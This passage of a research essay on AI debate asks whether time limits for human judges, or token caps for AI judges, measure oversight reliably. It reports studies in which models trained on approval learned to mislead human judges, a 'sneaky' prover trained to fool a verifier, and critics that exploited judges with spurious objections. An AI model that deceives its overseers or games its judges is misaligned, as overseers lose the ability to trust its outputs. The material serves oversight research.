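| Stories, predicted debate verdicts | 3 minutes | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
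| Stories, predicted general preferences | 3 minutes | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple check | 10 minutes | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models at either task, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. False approvals were counted only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. The judges' 41.5% accuracy is below chance, but Wen and colleagues counted undecided judges as rejecting the output, so some of the errors came from judges who were unsure about a correct answer.

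The judges put in at least as much effort after the AI systems were trained as before. On the stories they used the full three minutes both times. On the programs their average time rose from 540 seconds to 558, and they wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the readers and for 90% of the students, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

The researchers also trained models on the true answers instead of on approval. These models did get better at the tasks, and false approvals rose much less. So the kind of reward mattered, and training alone did not make people poor judges.

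### A dispute about the training

Later work has cast doubt on how far this experiment's results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The automatic substitute that gave the approval was never given the story. A model trained under these conditions can only learn to sound right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

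The critics then repeated the training for the version based on general preferences, using the full stories and a newer model. The share of right answers rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, though it didn't trade accuracy for approval as the original had. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or retrain the other two versions. They agree that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

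*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend leaving out the story as a way to simulate limited time, because a person in a hurry can't check a long article. But the human judges in their experiment had the story, and three minutes is enough to look up a quote.

Still, the dispute is mostly about why the arguments changed. Whatever was wrong with the training, people with the same three minutes judged the arguments less accurately after it, which shows that accuracy under a time limit depends on the author. How large the drop would be after well-run training is unknown. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found in a different setting that training on human feedback made a model more likely to make positive claims that the facts didn't support, but it didn't measure how well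 people could judge those claims under a time limit.

### Forty-five seconds for a maths solution

An AI author can also make a judge less accurate without being rewarded for persuading her. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a worked solution to a school maths problem was correct. They collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, worked for at most four hours, and never learned which verdicts were correct.

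The researchers first trained a model only to reach the right answer. It solved more problems, but people became slower and less accurate at checking its solutions. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible.

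Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model in a game with a *verifier*, a much smaller model that estimates whether a solution is correct. Half of the time, they told the large model to be helpful and rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. The other half, they told it to be "sneaky" and rewarded it for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. At the start of each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds, so mistakes that had fooled one verifier were less likely to fool the next.

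People checked the helpful solutions more quickly and more accurately over the rounds of training. By the end, they did as well as they had with solutions from before training, even though the model now solved many more problems. With the sneaky solutions, their accuracy started fairly high and fell from round to round. The evidence for this decline is much weaker, because it comes from an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit. They saw the solutions in order of training round over about a month, so tiredness might explain the decline, although practice would have raised their accuracy.

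The helpful model's solutions were easier to check, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the model trained purely for correctness. The researchers call this loss a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. This would also be a useful way to test time limits. If people with 45 seconds did better on the rewritten version, the difference could only come from the writing, because the underlying solution would be the same.

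### Would more time have helped?

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Kirchner and colleagues tried a longer limit after training, so we don't know whether more time would have restored people's accuracy. The answer depends on what the training changed. On the imaginary argument A, a judge was right 84% of the time after two minutes. If training halves the rate at which she learns from the argument, her accuracy at two minutes drops to 74%, and another two minutes bring it back to 84%. If training instead halves the highest d′ she can reach, her accuracy at two minutes drops to 69%, and it never rises above 76% however long she has.

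The longer maths solutions probably slowed people down, in which case more time would help. Convincing wrong answers seem more likely to lower the best accuracy people can reach, however much time they have. In the two-response experiments, most people who fell for a tempting wrong answer kept it even with unlimited time.

A score such as "70% correct in three minutes" therefore depends on both the judge and the kind of arguments being judged. A debater can affect the score without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can change how people interpret it. Obfuscated arguments are also a problem, because neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find their flaws.

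This matters for any limit that researchers set using arguments written by people, as in the 2022 debate experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition tried to change people's views on policy. They chose positions they expected to argue well and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people's views by 8.3 percentage points more than in a control group, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. These opinions couldn't be marked right or wrong, so the study can't show what happens to accuracy. But a judge who can handle a freelance writer's arguments in five minutes may not be able to handle an AI system's in the same time.

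### When the opponent trains too

In the two 2024 experiments, the judge saw only one side of the argument. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an opponent keeps a judge reliable while the AI author learns to persuade it. The judge was a weaker AI model that never changed, and the task was competition mathematics. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure the results.

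Without an opponent, the author won more and more approval while the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. The author's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic trained alongside the author and was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, the author's accuracy reached 74.7% and held up as training continued. An author trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

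The steadier judge matters more than the two extra points because, on questions without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop the training at the right moment.

This worked only with a word limit on the critic. In early trials without one, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long replies. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but leaves little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the author became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

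An opponent can therefore help or mislead a judge, depending on what it has learned and what the rules allow. Khan and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that human judges were more accurate when the researchers selected both debaters' arguments for persuasiveness. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, where only one side spoke, more persuasive arguments made people less accurate.

### Do comparisons between formats carry over?

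Even if accuracy under a time limit depends on who writes the arguments, experiments may still show which debate format is better. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argued that relative accuracy may be enough. If judges are right 90% of the time in a certain format, that figure might not hold with more advanced AI. A reliable difference between two formats seems more likely to last, and developers could still use it to choose between them.

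Some evidence suggests that a ranking can hold even when accuracy falls. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work on four kinds of oversight game. For a given gap in skill between the overseer and the system it oversees, debate had the highest success rate, though every success rate fell as that system grew stronger. In Wen and colleagues' results, people judged programs more accurately than stories both before and after training, although accuracy fell. But the programs' lead over the stories in the general-preferences version shrank from 9.5 points to 2.5, and the comparison was between tasks rather than debate formats.

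Comparisons between formats have been less consistent. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people became more accurate with debate and slightly less accurate (51% to 49%) with a single adviser using the same AI model. But in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, debate lost its ten-point lead over a single adviser when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, so changing who writes the arguments can erase a format's advantage.

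The result also depends on how often the adviser is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that debate's lead comes from experiments in which the adviser argues for the correct answer only half the time. It adds that, as far as was known, no published test with human judges had shown any oversight method beating a modern AI adviser that was free to choose its own answer. Suppose a judge accepts a correct adviser's answer 90% of the time and rejects a mistaken one's 60% of the time. Her accuracy is 75% if the adviser is right half the time, and 87% if the adviser is right nine times in ten. With the same judge and time limit, a debate format in which she scores 84% would do better than the first adviser and worse than the second.

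The judge's strength can change the order too. Kenton and colleagues let the author answer the critic. This extra turn didn't help with their usual judge, but it clearly helped after they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and restricting it to very short replies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly finds that debate's advantage over a single adviser shrinks as the judge gets stronger. If a short time limit weakens people in the same way, an experiment with hurried judges could lead researchers to add rounds that unhurried judges don't need, or to overestimate how much debate would help those judges.

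Irving and Askell wanted researchers to train the debaters before measuring the judges, because in an experiment with unpractised debaters, honesty might win only because nobody had learned to lie well. Practice can also change the result in debate's favour. When Kenton and colleagues used a critic that did not train alongside the author, the results were no better than with no critic, so researchers who stopped there would have rejected a format that later worked.

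## Do AI judges with a capped reasoning budget behave like hurried people?

Like people, AI judges usually become more accurate when they can reason for longer, up to a point. But a cap on an AI judge's reasoning doesn't stop it from reading the whole debate, and the problems that need the most reasoning from a model aren't always the ones that people find hardest.

If AI judges with a capped reasoning budget behaved more like hurried people, researchers could easily use them to test several time limits at several levels of argument complexity. The version of this experiment sketched earlier would take people about 620 hours, whereas a model can judge thousands of debates without getting tired or bored.

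### What a token cap limits

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their *reasoning budget* is the number of tokens they may use for it. Developers offer this as a setting. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, OpenAI's effort levels run from "none" to "max". Raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

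Lowering such a setting doesn't always make a model reason less. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, six kinds of reasoning problem at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low, and accuracy hardly changed on any task. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, while training determines how much a model writes for each problem. An experimenter who relied on the setting could repeat a weakness of the 90-second debate study, in which most judges finished before the limit.

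A safer method is to cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and make the model answer. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports doing this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that had to choose among given options. Reasoning budgets of up to 256 tokens brought no significant gain, because the model spent them restating the question. Beyond 512 tokens, accuracy rose steadily with the budget and reached 94.8% at 4,096, with most of the gain on hard questions that take several steps. People's speed–accuracy curves have a similar shape.

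The cap also has to be large enough for the judge to give an answer. *SLMJury* (2026) compares small AI judges limited to 10 tokens with judges allowed up to 8,192. Some models always reason before they answer, so they use up the 10 tokens before giving a verdict, whereas a person interrupted after a few seconds can at least guess.

The biggest difference is that a language model processes all the text it receives before it writes its first token, so even a judge capped at 10 tokens has had every argument and quote as input. A person under a short limit may not finish reading. An experimenter could shorten the debate the model sees, but that would take away evidence as well as time.

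The same cap also weakens some judges more than others. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares AI judges with and without written reasoning and finds that larger models have less to gain from it because they already judge more accurately without it. Extra reasoning may also add little for a model that already reasons at length. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), for example, moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort on GPQA mostly raised the cost.

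### Varying the budget and the problem together

*LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) came close to the crossed experiment, though its models solved problems instead of judging arguments. The researchers tested five open models on 12 kinds of problem, such as sorting a list or finding the four numbers in it whose sum is closest to a target. The lists had 10 to 100 items. For each problem, a model wrote up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers then cut this reasoning short at various points, starting at 1,000 tokens, and asked for an answer each time. Each model attempted 32 problems of each kind and length, which produced 19,200 pieces of reasoning in total.

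This resembles the response-signal technique from psychology, because the model doesn't know when it will be interrupted. The researchers also compare different stages of the same reasoning, so a model can't do better with a larger budget just because it happened to start with a better idea.

Longer lists made little difference on the easier kinds of problem, but on the harder kinds the models needed more reasoning as the lists grew. Computer scientists often measure a problem's complexity by the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case. This measure had a rank correlation of at most 0.21 with the number of tokens the models used. Sorting 80 numbers took more tokens than some problems that are much harder for ordinary algorithms, probably because the model has to write out the whole list without a mistake. Researchers therefore can't assume that adding steps to an argument makes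 it harder for an AI judge.

Wu and colleagues summarise each accuracy curve in one number, which they call LLM complexity. They plot accuracy against the logarithm of the budget and measure the share of the graph that lies above the curve. Problems ranked similarly on this measure across the five models, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. But the measure can't distinguish problems that a model solves with a bigger budget from problems that a bigger budget doesn't help it solve. Suppose the budgets are 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. A problem that a model gets right half the time at every budget has a complexity of 0.5. So does a problem on which its accuracy is 0% at the two smallest budgets, 50% at the middle one and 100% at the two largest.

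*The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), tested reasoning models including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of varying difficulty. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models without extended reasoning did about as well or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning helped on moderately hard ones. Every model failed on the hardest puzzles, seemingly regardless of its reasoning budget. As the models approached that level of difficulty, they started writing less reasoning, although they had budget left.

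Alex Lawsen, with Claude Opus as co-author, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test caused part of the collapse. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. At five tokens per move, 15 disks would need about 164,000 tokens, but the models were limited to 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, models did well. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution.

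Output limits don't explain the whole collapse, because the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes only 1,023 moves, or about 5,000 tokens, and the models were already mostly failing at that size. Output limits aren't a problem for a debate judge, since a verdict takes one word. But if a judge gives up early on a hard debate, as a bored person might, the test would underestimate how complex an argument the judge can handle.

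Longer reasoning can lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models easy questions with distracting details. One question was how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and it included an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit. Claude models gave more weight to the distractions as their reasoning got longer. OpenAI's models were less affected by them but tended to treat a question as a famous problem that it only resembled. A tighter cap would raise accuracy on such questions, whereas a harder argument lowers it.

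The models in both 2025 studies are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are out of date. Longer reasoning also doesn't always make models easier to mislead. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that the strongest models, such as GPT-5, can become less swayed by nudges like a preselected option when they reason more. For GPT-5, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, so a tight cap might make an AI judge easier to manipulate.

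### Do the same problems take people and models longest?

On many tasks they do. De Varda and colleagues (2025), as described by Hu and Wang, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more tokens on the problems that took people longer. The correlation within a task averaged 0.57 across seven tasks, which corresponds to about a third of the variation between problems. When Hu and Wang made sums harder, for example by adding a third number, their models wrote more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons.

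*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a similar link when people and models choose the most likely explanation, even after accounting for question length. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) extends the comparison to decisions about which online posts to remove.

The match isn't general, though. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) finds no overall correspondence on tasks with made-up words. Wu and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between their complexity measure and an AI model's estimates of how difficult people find 200 maths problems.

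Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that a correlation doesn't show that the same difficulties slow down people and models. These studies also don't test the effect of a time limit. They compare the time people used with the tokens models used, without measuring how much accuracy each would lose if interrupted halfway. Two judges who take equally long over a debate could lose very different amounts of accuracy.

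### People and AI judges reading the same debates

The October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues is the most direct comparison of human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements on subjects such as nuclear fusion. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights by banning them in the 1970s. The false statement was that the government had funded research into such flights and decided they weren't viable.

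Each participant first answered a general question about the subject, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people who answered correctly and incorrectly, dropping people at random from the larger group when necessary. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a single debate and chose again. Comparing the two choices separates what people learned from what they already knew, but not from the effect of considering the same question twice.

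Of the 92 people in the debate group, 19 switched to the right answer and four switched away from it, which raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. Those with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the rest went from 61.7% to 70.2%. The 80 people who heard from a single adviser became no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. These results support debate, but the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The nine-point gap between the groups' final scores is also too small to be conclusive with so few people.

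The table shows how the AI judges did when the researchers gave them no prior belief to hold.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
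| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Many of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so the larger models had little left to learn. The researchers also told models to hold a false general belief so that they would start out wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Neither recovered as well as the people with false beliefs, but the models may have been following the instruction to hold one.

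Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27.3% of the time when it came second. Because of this order effect, its final score looks like that of a hurried person who is guessing. Matching a capped model to a hurried person by average accuracy could therefore hide different kinds of mistakes.

Carro and colleagues report no time limit for reading a debate and no token cap for the AI judges. A debate had at most 600 words, which takes under two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the researchers excluded people who finished very quickly. The experiment therefore compares unhurried people with models that could reason freely. The researchers did not analyse how judging time related to accuracy.

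One part of the study does suggest that extra time can make little difference to accuracy. Some participants discussed the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes and then answered again. Their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%, but their accuracy went from 63% to 62%.

### Weak AI judges that debate did help

The May 2026 study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* got better results with AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluated solutions that the proposer defended without a critic.

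The researchers scored judges from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepted every solution would not score well. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, although one gain shrank to seven points with a simpler prompt. It made no clear difference in the other two.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked what the critic said. The researchers reviewed the judges' written responses to see whether the judges had worked through the solution themselves. GPT-OSS-20B had done so in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the proposer, but in 31% when it also heard from a critic, whose view it tended to summarise instead of testing.

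Differences in setup explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. A judge of a computer program can check an objection without outside information, for example by working through an input that supposedly makes the program fail, while a judge of a claim about the 1970s can only compare the claim with what it remembers. The debaters in the May study also chose their sides, whereas Carro and colleagues assigned them, so one debater always had to defend a false statement.

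Gemini 3 Flash was a judge in both studies. It gained 14 points on the logic puzzles, only 12.5% of which it could solve by itself, and three points on the factual statements, where it started at 93% accuracy.

### How far a token cap can replace a time limit

A token cap is a sensible way to study AI judges themselves, since developers already use them in debate training. It is a poor substitute for a human time limit when the main difficulty is reading all the text. It should work better for short arguments that take a lot of thought, because a time limit on those mostly restricts people's thinking too. Even then, a model can refer back to every line of the debate, while a person may lose track of an earlier assumption.

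Capped models could still help researchers decide which experiments to run with people. In the May 2026 study, researchers tried a larger judge by rerunning only the judging step on saved debates, and they could do the same with a series of token caps. A cap might increase the advantage of debate by making the judge less accurate without it, or reduce the advantage by leaving the judge too few tokens to check the critic's claims. Human judges could then read a sample of the same debates under several time limits. This comparison is needed to learn how many tokens correspond to ninety seconds. If the models' accuracy rose with more tokens in the same way that people's rose with more time, and both levelled off at low accuracy on the same debates, a cap could replace some of the human judging.
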